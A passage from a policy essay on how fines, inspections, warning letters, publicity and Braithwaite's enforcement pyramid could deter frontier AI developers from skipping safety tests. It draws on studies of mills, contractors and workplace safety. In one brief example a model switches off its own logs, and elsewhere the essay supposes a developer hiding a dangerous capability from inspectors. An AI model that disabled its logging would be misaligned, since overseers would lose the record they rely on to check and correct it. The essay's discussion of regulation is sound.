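The EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion. This is enough to deter a violation that brings the one-month gain if *p* is at least 28 per cent, but not one that brings the three-year gain, even if punishment is certain. Three per cent of a year's turnover is about eleven days' revenue, so the fine alone cannot deter a violation that earns more than that.

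The maximum fine may be much lower for a fast-growing company, because it depends on turnover "in the preceding financial year". If the developer in the example had a turnover of only $15 billion that year, the maximum would be $0.45 billion, and *p* would have to be at least 93 per cent to deter it from breaking the rules for even the one-month gain.

Article 101 does not specify which event the financial year must precede. If that event is the decision to impose the fine, the ceiling would rise during a slow case against a growing company. Suppose the Commission decides three years after the violation, and the company's turnover in the year before the decision was $150 billion. The Commission could then impose up to $4.5 billion. At a 20 per cent annual return, that would equal about $2.6 billion at the time of the violation, so growth would more than make up for the delay. But the Commission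 must also keep the fine proportionate and take account of any commitments the company has made, so a developer has reason to expect less than the maximum.

California's maximum fine is far lower, at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity, according to SB 53's penalty clause as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than eleven minutes. Even if punishment were certain, the state would need to prove about 420 separate violations, each fined at the maximum, to cancel the one-month gain. The clause has no rule for counting violations when, for example, a company ignores its safety plan for ninety days. The bill's drafters cut the maximum from $10 million, which is less than two hours' revenue for the same company, in response to opponents' concerns, according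 to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

A $1 million penalty may be enough to make a company publish a transparency report, which might cost $200,000 to write. It is far too small to make the company run the tests the report should describe if skipping them is worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

*G* also depends on what rivals do. As in the earlier example of two companies, a fine that deters a developer when most others obey may be too low once several of them stop.

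### The deterrence trap

A legislature could raise these ceilings, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Coffee called this limit the deterrence trap. He gave the example of a company with $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of punishment is 8 per cent, the fine must be at least $12.5 million to deter it, but raising the fine above $10 million adds no deterrence.

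The trap is most likely where violations are profitable and easy to hide. Coffee observed that customers often don't know that a product has exposed them to a hazard, so they have no reason to complain. The same applies to AI safety tests. In the example, when *p* is 0.1, a fine of $30 billion is needed to deter a violation that yields the three-year gain. That is more than seven months' revenue. A developer may be unable to raise that sum, especially if it has already committed its money to computing power.

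Large fines also hurt people who had no part in the violation. A company may dismiss workers, or raise prices if its customers have few alternatives. Coffee added that an innocent company may settle a case to avoid even a small chance of a ruinous penalty.

Judges and prosecutors see these effects and often seek or impose smaller fines than the law allows. In an American price-fixing case over electrical equipment in the 1950s, the average company paid $16,550. General Electric paid the largest fine, $437,500, which was about 0.1 per cent of its total profit. A government that hopes its country's AI companies will beat foreign rivals would have another reason to be lenient. Raising the maximum fine might then do little to raise the fine developers expect.

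### Sanctions that avoid the trap

A law can punish the executives who decided to break it. They usually gain much less from a violation than the company does, so a smaller penalty may deter them, and a court can imprison someone who could not pay a large fine. But a company could blame a junior manager, replace them and keep the same targets. Coffee therefore recommended punishing both the company and the individual. Article 101 and California's penalty clause penalise the developer and set no separate penalties for its executives. A law that did so would also need to punish executives who deliberately avoid learning about a risk, since otherwise they could use their ignorance as a defence.

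Coffee proposed an "equity fine", which would make a convicted company issue new shares and give them to a fund for crime victims. If the company has nine million shares and issues one million more, the fund owns a tenth of it. The company keeps its cash, so it has less reason to dismiss workers, and the existing shareholders bear the loss.

A fine paid in shares would suit companies that are worth far more than the cash they hold, which Coffee thought was common among young, fast-growing firms. A developer valued at $500 billion with only $10 billion to spare could not pay a $25 billion fine in cash, but it could give up 5 per cent of its shares. Executives who own shares would lose money too. Coffee suggested that the proportion could rise with each conviction, from 1 per cent to 5 and then 20.

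Coffee also expected managers to fear that a rival would buy the fund's shares and take over the company. This threat would be weak at a company whose founders control most of the votes. Shares that do not trade on a stock exchange are also hard to value. And if the state benefits from a fund that owns part of a developer, it has a reason to want the developer to make more money. His plan for an independent trustee would reduce this conflict of interest, but the fund would still profit from any later violation that went undetected.

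A court can order a company to hand over what it gained from breaking a rule, with no fixed ceiling. Unless punishment is certain, that order alone does not deter, because the company keeps the profit whenever it escapes. If the probability of punishment, *p*, is 0.5, the company can still expect to keep half of its gain, *G*. To deter it, the court must add a fine of at least *G* × (1 − *p*)/*p*, which in the one-month example is $0.42 billion at a *p* of 0.5 and about $3.8 billion at a *p* of 0.1. The court must also work out how much of the company's revenue came from releasing the model early, which the company would surely dispute.

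A penalty that grows every day gives a company a reason to stop a violation that the regulator has already found. It works well when a company refuses to hand over documents, because the refusal is obvious and *p* is close to 1. The daily rate still has to exceed the daily gain. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that a US Senate bill introduced in September would allow up to $250,000 per violation per day. The developer in the example gains about $14 million a day from its early release, or 56 times as much. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but does not set a rate.

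If a company gained a month by skipping tests, a regulator could make it wait before releasing its next model. Assuming a month's lead is worth the same both times, the delay must be at least 1/*p* months to deter the company, where *p* is the chance of being caught. That is two months if *p* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.1. The company does not need cash to comply, and officials do not need to estimate the lead's value in money. They would still need the legal power to impose the delay, and it would hurt customers who were waiting for the model. The delay also helps rivals. This makes it a stronger threat, but it could reward a rival that is equally careless and has escaped detection.

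A government could instead pay companies to comply. The criminologist John Braithwaite argued in *Rewards and Regulation* (2002) that firms tend to look for ways to manipulate such payments, and that punishment is generally more useful to a regulator than rewards. Rewards can work when performance is easy to measure and the firm is weak compared with the regulator, but frontier developers meet neither condition. Braithwaite also found that informal rewards such as praise are fairly consistently useful.

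### When a fine becomes a price

A fine that is too small may increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels.

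In the centres with the fine, the average number of parents arriving late rose from 8 a week before the fine to about 16 while it applied. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but late arrivals did not fall, averaging about 19 a week over the last four weeks of the study. Late arrivals did not change noticeably in the four centres that never had a fine.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents new information. Their contract had not mentioned a penalty for lateness, so they may have feared that repeated lateness would lead to something serious, such as the centre excluding their child. The fine gave them reason to believe that a small payment was the worst that could happen, and they still believed this after the fine was removed. The paper's title points to another possible explanation. Parents may have felt they ought not to impose on the teachers, but once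 there was a fine, they felt they were paying for a service.

The information explanation could apply to AI developers. Their lawyers can read the maximum penalties in the law, but they don't know how severe a regulator will be in practice. If the first company to skip a dangerous-capability test receives only a small fine, its rivals will learn that this is the likely penalty. A regulator can reduce this danger by making clear that a company that pays the fine must still stop the violation, and by having a stronger sanction available. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has had such a sanction since August 2026, when it became able to restrict access to a model in the EU.

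The second explanation is harder to apply to a company, which does not feel guilty towards a teacher and whose finance department may have treated fines as a cost all along. But some of its employees may think that skipping a safety test is simply wrong, and a published penalty of $1 million could weaken their case in a meeting about a release worth hundreds of millions. In *The Limits of Economism in Controlling Harmful Corporate Conduct* (1982), John Braithwaite likewise saw several disadvantages in relying on economic incentives instead of legal prohibition.

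The fine in the day-care experiment was small, and parents knew that the centre would notice their lateness. The experiment therefore does not show that all fines backfire, and Gneezy and Rustichini thought it easy to imagine that a very large fine would have stopped parents from coming late. The result is a reason to avoid token fines for serious violations, but a regulator cannot use it to work out how large a fine on a frontier developer must be, and no comparable experiment exists for these developers.

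### Whether developers calculate in this way

A developer needs an estimate of *p* to calculate the expected fine, *p* × *F*, but it has no record of AI Act fines on which to base one. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the AI Office could open its first formal cases in December 2026 or January 2027. Until developers see how such cases end, one may think that *p* is 5 per cent and another that it is 50 per cent. To deter both, a regulator has to plan for the lower estimate, which requires a fine ten times as large as the higher estimate would.

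Attitudes to risk matter more when nobody knows the odds. Coffee cited experiments in which businesspeople made riskier decisions in small groups than alone, perhaps because the group made them more optimistic. He acknowledged that the finding was puzzling, and the experiments used role-playing rather than decisions at real companies. Still, if the executives of an AI company have succeeded by taking large risks, they may be less afraid of an unlikely fine than the formula assumes. Under Becker's theory, spending more on investigators would then be better than raising the maximum penalty.

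A developer may also want things other than profit. If its leaders care most about building the most advanced AI first, money may not compensate them for losing their lead, in which case no fine based on extra sales would be large enough. If they care about preventing a disaster or keeping their researchers, they may comply even when the expected fine is small. The fine needed to deter a developer could therefore be higher or lower than the formula gives, because the formula assumes that the developer cares only about profit.

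Researchers disagree about how well deterrence works on companies. Braithwaite and Geis, in *On Theory and Action for Corporate Crime Control*, argued that deterrence had been discredited for traditional crime but could succeed against corporate crime. *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime* concludes that companies respond to risks and rewards but are less sensitive to legal threats than the classic deterrence model predicts. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, argued that criminal liability could deter companies but has largely failed to do so in the United States, where prosecutors often agree to defer or drop charges and courts give generous credit for compliance plans that did not work. If he is right, weak enforcement explains at least part of the disappointing record, and a developer would give more weight to what regulators have done to other companies than to the maximum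 penalty in the statute.

The largest problem is that a company could cause more harm than it could pay for. Suppose that skipping a test earns a company $420 million and creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would cause $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society loses on average. But if the company is worth $500 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is at most $50 million. If it fears only the penalty that would follow a disaster, it will skip the test.

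In the worst case, neither the company nor the court would survive, so no one could pay or collect a fine. A regulator therefore has to punish the company for skipping the test, whether or not any harm follows. Even then, a fine that satisfies the formula only makes the violation unprofitable. A company that misjudges *p*, or whose leaders want something other than money, may still take the risk, and skipping the test once could be enough to cause this kind of harm.

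## What inspections, warning letters, fines and publicity have achieved

Companies judge how likely punishment is partly by what they see regulators do, so researchers have studied how companies behaved after regulators sent letters, inspected sites, imposed fines or publicised violations. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, gathered 265 studies of laws, inspections and sanctions aimed at companies. Most of the average effects they could calculate pointed towards better compliance, and a few pointed towards worse. Few were statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain most of them. Studies with weaker designs tended to report larger effects, so readers can't judge a large effect without knowing how the study was done.

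### Warning letters

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires contractors to hold a certificate before they disturb lead paint in older homes, preschools and childcare facilities. Although contractors with trained staff can apply online, only about 3 per cent of the Californian contractors whom the rule probably covered had a certificate. The maximum penalty was $40,576 per violation, but the agency inspected fewer than 0.5 per cent of renovators a year, so they had little reason to fear a fine.

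With the agency's staff, Short, Toffel and colleagues (2026), in *Sending a Message*, tested whether a letter could improve compliance without any extra inspections. They divided 25,000 uncertified contractors at random into five groups of 5,000. One group received no letter. Another received a plain letter that explained the rule, mentioned the penalties and offered help with applying. The other three groups received the same letter with a few added sentences:

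- In the deterrence letter, the agency warned that it gave priority to inspecting uncertified firms and that many of them ended up paying penalties.
- In the market letter, it pointed out that the retailer Home Depot hired only certified contractors for work on older housing.
- In the moral letter, it described how lead harms children and adults, and told contractors that the health of their community depended on them.

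Within four months, 736 contractors had obtained a certificate. The table gives the percentage of each group that did so.

| Letter | Never certified before | Certificate had lapsed | All contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Plain | 2.2% | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| Deterrence | 3.3% | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| Moral | 1.9% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Market | 1.5% | 5.7% | 2.5% |

Any letter worked much better than none. Adding the threat raised the rate by half among contractors who had never had a certificate, but made no clear difference among those whose certificates had lapsed. The market letter did worse than the plain one in both groups, and the moral letter did worse among contractors with lapsed certificates.

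Short and colleagues suspect that contractors who had never dealt with the agency thought it did not know about them, until they received a letter addressed to them by name. Contractors who had once held a certificate may already have known how rarely inspectors came, or may have needed only a reminder.

Because contractors were assigned to groups at random, the letters almost certainly caused these differences. But even among contractors who received the most effective letter, more than 95 per cent did not obtain a certificate, although some may not have done work that the rule covers. The researchers counted certificates but did not measure lead dust in homes, so they cannot say how much of the improvement was real compliance. They warn that the threat may lose its effect once contractors notice that no inspector has come.

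In 1995, 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers in Minnesota received a similar threat, in a letter saying that the returns they were about to file would be "closely examined". *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, by Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, compared them with taxpayers who had received no letter. People on low and middle incomes paid more after the warning, especially if they had more opportunity to evade tax. But the income that high earners reported fell sharply relative to the comparison group's, according to the same researchers' *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998).

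The researchers suggest that high earners reported less after receiving the letters because a tax audit can be a negotiation. A rich taxpayer who expects an auditor to dispute the return may start with a low figure so that there is something to concede. The explanation fits the result, but the experiment did not test it. The letters were also spread across all income groups, so the size of the fall among high earners is uncertain.

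When a transparency report is due, an AI developer is probably like a contractor with a lapsed certificate. It knows the rule and the regulator, and complying takes little effort, so a plain reminder may be enough. But when it has to assess a model's risks, it is probably more like the high earners, because it has expert advisers and the right answer is open to dispute.

Suppose the AI Office tells a developer that it will closely examine the risk assessment for the developer's next model. The company's lawyers might remove every tentative finding from the draft. They might also leave out a safeguard the company already intends to adopt, so that the company can offer it later as a concession. The assessment would then be less informative and the model no safer. This is less likely if the AI Office asks for the original test records as well as the company's summary.

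According to Short and colleagues, moral appeals to taxpayers increased compliance in some experiments but had no effect or reduced it in others. In a trial by the criminologist Barak Ariel, companies that received a moral message claimed more tax deductions. A letter about the dangers of AI seems unlikely to change how a developer behaves if its chief executive already warns about them in public.

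Telling firms how they compare with their peers looks more promising. In an experiment by Dietrich Earnhart and Paul Ferraro, facilities complied better with wastewater limits after receiving a letter that compared their discharges with those of their peers. Such letters could help where a developer would test its models properly if it knew its rivals were doing the same. The EPA researchers decided against telling contractors what their peers did, because most contractors were breaking the rule.

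### Inspections

The best evidence on inspections comes from workplace safety. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts have randomly chosen some workplaces to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5 per cent and the cost of injury claims by 26 per cent, with no detectable harm to sales or employment.

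*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* compares randomly inspected workplaces with uninspected ones in the same industry and region, because the researchers did not know which other workplaces had been eligible for selection. The comparison group was therefore not random, so the U.S. Department of Labor's review of the paper rates the causal evidence as moderate.

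The same researchers later studied a federal programme that covered 13,251 of the most dangerous workplaces between 2001 and 2010 and chose which to inspect by a proper lottery. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over about four years. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9 per cent over five years.

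The two figures probably differ mainly because they measure different things. The 3 per cent figure comes from comparing all the workplaces the lottery chose with all those it did not. But inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces, and they later visited about a quarter of the rest for other reasons. The effect of an actual visit should therefore be larger than 3 per cent, but still modest.

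Inspections that end in a penalty seem to achieve more than those that don't. In *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*, Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012) studied manufacturing firms in Pennsylvania from 1998 to 2005. Injuries fell by 19 to 24 per cent a year in the two years after an inspection with a penalty, but inspections without one had no such effect. An earlier study, *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, found that injuries fell by 22 per cent after inspections with penalties and found no apparent effect from the rest.

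However, inspectors impose penalties where they find serious hazards, and those workplaces have the most room to improve. Where an inspector finds nothing wrong, there may be nothing to fix. Some of the difference between inspections with and without penalties may therefore come from the hazards inspectors found rather than from the penalties.

The effect of inspections has also changed over time. Gray and Mendeloff (2004), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, estimated that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries by about 15 per cent in the years after 1979, by 8 per cent in 1987–91 and by a statistically insignificant 1 per cent in 1992–98. They could not explain the decline. The effect of one agency's inspections changed this much within twenty years, so estimates from factories are a poor basis for predicting a precise effect on AI companies.

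The effect also depends on the size of the business. Haviland and colleagues found no effect at workplaces with more than 250 employees. *When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) found that paper mills belonging to larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. This may be because large firms have safety staff who have already found most of what an inspector would notice. Frontier developers are large companies with their own safety teams, so inspecting them may achieve little unless further enforcement action follows.

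Mendeloff and Gray (2005) discuss how inspections can also work by redirecting managers' attention. Managers cannot attend to everything, so they concentrate on what seems most important at the time, and an inspector who finds a serious problem can change their priorities. If engineers at an AI developer had reported a fault but their managers had not read the report, an official's question to the chief executive could get the fault fixed without any threat of a fine.

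An inspection that misses violations may reduce compliance. Kasper and Alm's laboratory experiment on tax, *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, found that people complied more after an audit that was effective at detecting undeclared income, but less after an ineffective one. Laboratory participants have little at stake, but the result makes sense. If the AI Office tested a model and missed a dangerous capability that the developer already knew about, the developer would learn that it could hide the next one.

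### Fines and their effect on other firms

Punishing one firm can change the conduct of others, which researchers call general deterrence. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, looked for this effect in OSHA's randomly assigned inspections. In the four years after an inspection at one workplace, serious injury rates fell by 2.2 per cent at the same firm's other sites, and by 7.7 per cent at its other sites in the same OSHA region. The researchers detected no effect on neighbouring workplaces of other firms, even in the same industry.

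Fines seem to have a wider effect. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large US pulp and paper mills, using records from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had to report its discharges every month, so the records covered violations even when no inspector had visited. In those nine years, regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000, for exceeding the limits on two standard pollutants.

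In the year after a mill was fined, the probability of a violation fell by about 64 per cent across all the mills in that state. Adding the extra effect on the fined mill raised the overall reduction only to 67 per cent, and this extra effect was not statistically significant. Shimshack and Ward conclude that mills learned from fines on other mills that the regulator was willing to punish, and revised their expectations.

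Shimshack and Ward found no effect from the 44 formal notices and orders that did not require payment. In the experiment on contractors, by contrast, a letter multiplied the number of certificates, but many of the contractors may not have known about the rule or may have thought that nobody was watching. The mills measured their own discharges and sent the figures to the regulator, so a notice gave them little new information. AI developers are more like the mills, so the effect of a warning on them should depend mainly on what they expect to happen if they ignore it. The Norwegian firms that corrected violations after a warning letter faced fines or prosecution if they ignored it.

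The 64 per cent figure should be treated with some caution. Only about 2 per cent of the mills were in violation in an average month, so a fall of this size would bring the rate to a little under 1 per cent. The mills also reported their own discharges, and some might have hidden violations for fear of a fine. Shimshack and Ward compared reports from months with and without an inspector present and found no sign of this.

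Their method cannot fully rule out a different explanation, because regulators do not impose fines at random. A state that appointed a stricter official might have begun both to fine mills and to press them informally. The estimated effect of the fines would then include the effect of the informal pressure, which the records would not show.

In 2011, Wayne Gray and Jay Shimshack reviewed the research on environmental enforcement. According to Short and colleagues, the review found that monitoring and enforcement reduced violations and emissions, and also had a substantial effect on firms that the regulator had not targeted. Because Shimshack co-wrote the study of mills, the review is not entirely independent of it.

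A fine can deter other firms only if their managers hear about it. Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan surveyed 233 manufacturing firms for a paper published in 2005. Firms that could recall more examples of enforcement against others were more likely to say they had acted to improve their own environmental performance. The survey cannot show that the examples led firms to act, because managers who care about pollution may also pay more attention to news about it.

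### Publicity

In 2009, OSHA tried to make managers hear about penalties by telling its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. The agency's head, David Michaels, called this "regulation by shaming".

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) measures the effect of OSHA's press releases by comparing the neighbours of workplaces with penalties just above and just below the threshold for publicity. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was more likely to issue a press release about the first. If the neighbours of workplaces just above the threshold complied better, the press releases were probably the reason. OSHA had not announced the threshold, so firms had no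 reason to argue their penalties down to just under it, and there is no sign in the data that they did.

Neighbouring workplaces did comply better. In the earlier, 2017 version of Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming*, inspectors later found about 0.45 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres if the original penalty was just above the threshold for a press release rather than just below it. But offices did not follow the rule strictly, and crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each press release, a fall of 73 per cent from the comparison group's average of 2.36.

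Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) reports that the effect weakened with distance, to about 36 per cent within 10 kilometres and 30 per cent within 50. Workplaces in other sectors did not change. Inspections triggered by deaths or other very serious accidents also fell at nearby workplaces in the same sector, so the improvement was not limited to paperwork.

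Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 inspections to prevent as many violations as one press release. His earlier estimate, which counted only workplaces within five kilometres, was at least 40, so the figure depends heavily on how far the effect is assumed to reach. The comparison is also somewhat misleading because OSHA must inspect a workplace and find serious violations before it can issue such a press release, so publicity adds to the effect of inspections but cannot replace them.

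A press release could work by making managers expect an inspection, or by making them fear how other people would react to bad publicity. Johnson found more support for the second explanation. If neighbouring workplaces had been trying to guess what OSHA would check next, they might have concentrated on the kinds of violation the press release described, but they did not. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that compliance improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak. Publicity probably gave workers an argument for safer conditions, and employers gave way where workers had the power to press it.

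This is one of the better studies of enforcement, but its main figure is less precise than it looks. The figure comes from dividing a small difference by 0.26, which makes any error in that difference almost four times as large. The study also measures only the effect of publicising penalties of about $40,000, mostly on factories and building sites, so it cannot show what would happen with much larger penalties or better-known companies.

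### Certainty, severity and the fading of effects

The evidence suggests that the chance of a fine matters more than its size, although the deterrence formula gives them equal weight. Short and colleagues cite broad agreement among researchers on this point, including a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. The contractors in California fit the pattern. Few had obtained a certificate despite a penalty of over $40,000, but more did so when the agency drew attention to its inspections.

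The study of mills suggests the same. Shimshack and Ward estimate that a 1 per cent increase in the size of fines reduced violations by about 0.11 per cent, so doubling a fine would reduce them by roughly a tenth. Imposing a fine at all reduced violations by almost two-thirds. The estimate for size is rough because the study had only 24 fines to examine.

The size of the penalty still matters. Shimshack and Ward cite research by Sarah Stafford, who found that violations of American hazardous-waste rules fell after the maximum penalty rose. Short and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dietrich Earnhart and Lana Friesen, which found that when punishment was already fairly likely and fairly severe, making it more likely improved compliance more than making it more severe. Raising a penalty probably does little unless firms believe they might have to pay it.

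These findings come from violations that usually cost little to avoid. A contractor had to fill in a form, and a mill could often stay within its limits through better maintenance and closer attention. A fine of $48,000 could outweigh the savings from skipping these steps, especially if managers also feared bad publicity or a worse relationship with the regulator. By contrast, a frontier developer could gain more from an early release than the largest fine the law allows, so it could still profit even if it were certain to be fined.

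Most effects also fade. Violations at the mills were 64 per cent lower in the first year after a fine and about 27 per cent lower in the second, though the second figure was not statistically significant. The effect of an extra inspection at a mill had almost disappeared by the second year. In the EPA experiment, three-quarters of the new certificates came within a month of the letters. Press releases are the exception, because their effect on neighbouring workplaces lasted for at least the three years that Johnson studied.

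### What this means for a handful of famous companies

There are probably fewer than ten frontier developers, and journalists write about them every day. Some of the effects found in other industries are therefore weaker for these developers, and others could be stronger.

Warning letters will probably have much less effect on frontier developers, who know that regulators are aware of them. The threat worked best on contractors who may have thought the agency had never heard of them. A letter could still change what a developer expects if it contains new information, such as the date on which officials will examine a particular test.

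Publicity is harder to judge. A press release about an unknown poultry plant may be the first thing its neighbours have read about its safety record, but one more critical article about a famous AI company adds much less unless it contains facts that journalists could not have found themselves. Regulators can obtain such facts, but readers of the anonymised incident summaries from California and New York may be unable to tell which company was at fault, in which case the summaries would do little to shame it.

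If publicity works mainly through employees, it will probably have more effect at AI companies where many employees joined because they cared about safety. AI researchers have some of the power that a union gives factory workers, because they could leave for a rival. But they have less personal stake in demanding another month of testing than factory workers have in demanding a guard on a machine. The testing would mostly protect strangers, and the researchers may own shares that would gain from an early release.

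Fines could deter other developers more quickly than they deterred other mills. Every other developer will know about the first fine within hours, and their lawyers will read the decision closely. But a case is also easier to explain away in a small industry. A rival may decide that its own position is different because the fined company was unusually careless or had annoyed the regulator. A fine in one place may also reveal little about regulators elsewhere. For example, a developer could not infer from a $1 million penalty in California how severe the European Commission intends to be.

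The small number of companies also makes it harder to remind them regularly that they could be fined. The 217 mills received 24 fines in nine years, or about one a year for every 81 mills. At the same rate, a group of eight developers would receive about one fine every ten years. If the effect of a fine fades within about two years, as it seems to have done among the mills, developers would go most of the decade without a recent fine to deter them.

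To prevent this, a regulator would have to punish developers much more often than American states punished paper mills. It could act on clear violations, such as a late incident report or a missing safety framework, rather than wait for a major case. But the fines for these would be small, so the regulator would need to make clear that it would punish a skipped safety test much more severely. Otherwise developers could conclude that every violation carries only a small penalty, as the parents in Haifa seem to have concluded about arriving late.

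## Escalating from persuasion to punishment: the enforcement pyramid

A regulator that can send letters, inspect, fine and publicise violations has to decide what to do first and when to escalate. The best-known answer is the enforcement pyramid, which ranks responses from mild ones at the base, which officials use often, to severe ones at the top, which they use rarely. The criminologist John Braithwaite described it in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1990), and he and Ian Ayres developed it in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

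In John Braithwaite's example, officials first try to persuade the company to obey. If that fails, they send a warning letter, then impose a civil penalty (a fine that does not need a criminal conviction), and then prosecute. If the company still refuses, they suspend its licence or shut its plant, and as a last resort they revoke the licence for good. When the company starts to cooperate, they forgive it and return to persuasion. Braithwaite thought regulators could use different steps, as long as the series starts gently and can end very severely.

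Suppose the AI Office hears about the developer whose model switches off its logs. An official would first call the company and ask what it was doing about the fault. The company would get a formal letter only if it did nothing, and a fine only if it ignored the letter.

The severe steps give managers a reason to take a regulator's phone call seriously, but the steps in between matter too. John Braithwaite pointed out that some agencies had no effective power except to withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air, for example, was so drastic that an agency could hardly ever do it, and its threats had little credibility. A regulator with a range of penalties can choose one that fits the violation.

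John Braithwaite and his colleagues sorted 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced the law. One group had enormous powers but almost never used them, and Braithwaite called these regulators "benign big guns". The Reserve Bank could take over banks, and the Broadcasting Tribunal could close a station, yet a lawyer for a consumer group described the tribunal's approach as "regulation by raised eyebrows". Braithwaite suggested that the more severe an agency's strongest sanction is, the more the agency can achieve by persuasion. He acknowledged that his data could not show whether these agencies were effective.

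On this theory, persuasion should work better in the EU than in California, because the European Commission can impose far larger fines and restrict access to a model. A developer that ignores a warning in California risks little further punishment.

John Braithwaite also proposed a pyramid for whole industries. A government first lets an industry regulate itself. If companies abuse this freedom, it moves to enforced self-regulation, in which they write their own rules and the state makes them comply. It then imposes detailed rules, with punishment at first discretionary and finally mandatory. California's SB 53 is close to enforced self-regulation, because developers must follow safety plans that they write themselves. Developers have some interest in one another's conduct, because a scandal at one company could bring stricter rules for all of them.

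### Braithwaite's six premises

The case for the pyramid rests on six premises about companies and regulators, and some of them fit AI developers better than others.

**Companies have mixed motives.** John Braithwaite assumed that most companies obey the law most of the time because it is the law, that some obey only when it is profitable, and that the same executive can act from either motive at different times. The research on Danish farmers and Australian taxpayers supports the idea of mixed motives. His assumption that most companies obey most of the time because it is the law is more doubtful, since among the Norwegian firms it held only for serious violations.

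**Calculating companies will exploit a regulator that only persuades.** The best test comes from the Netherlands, where the financial regulator requires about 7,000 financial intermediaries to complete a long self-assessment every year. For *The Tone from Above* (2018), Van Duin, Dekker and colleagues worked with the regulator. Some firms received letters that offered help, described shared goals and had a supportive tone. Others received strict letters that only said where to find information. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that the supportive letters would improve the quality of firms' reports. Instead, the supportive letters made the reports worse, except among firms with a long-term orientation.

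The Dutch result is a warning for the AI laws, which also depend on what companies choose to tell the state. A developer focused mainly on its next release may treat a friendly regulator as a weak one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that self-regulation alone will probably not be enough for frontier models, although it can help build the organisations and standards that formal regulation needs.

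**Frequent punishment can destroy goodwill.** Coercion could backfire among the Danish farmers, and two posts on the blog Regulatory Frontlines, *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) and *Responsive regulation (4)*, collected further evidence on escalation in practice. According to the second post, harsh enforcement can make sceptical firms more sceptical, which leads to harsher enforcement. Researchers on Dutch food safety called this pattern a "vicious circle of antagonism". By contrast, compliance improved after fines on American paper mills, but regulators fined them so rarely that the result is evidence only about occasional punishment.

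**Punishing companies takes more of a regulator's time and money than persuading them.** John Braithwaite wrote that a highly punitive mining inspectorate "will spend more time in court than in mines". An AI developer would certainly contest a fine of more than a billion dollars. Persuading a developer still takes expertise, because officials need to understand the tests well enough to argue with the engineers who ran them. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, which would be affordable with so few companies.

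**When regulators punish often, companies learn to resist.** They share legal tactics and look for loopholes, and the state writes increasingly specific rules to close them. Inspectors then concentrate on simple, visible violations and neglect the underlying problems. AI regulators could easily do the same, because it is much easier to prove that a required web page is missing than that an evaluation was poor. But persuasion does not end the search for loopholes. Valerie Braithwaite describes research on talks between rich countries and offshore financial centres. The talks gave weaker states a voice but set no agreed limit on how far either side could go in manipulating tax rules.

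**Fast-changing technology is a better reason for flexible rules than for patience with developers.** Detailed rules go out of date, so regulators must rely on persuasion, appealing to a rule's purpose. This is plainly true of AI, and *From Principles to Rules* recommends starting with broad requirements, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. But the paper combines these with close oversight, and says it might make sense to require a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) before a developer deploys a new system. If regulators wait for persuasion to work, a developer may release another model in the meantime.

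### When tit-for-tat makes compliance worthwhile

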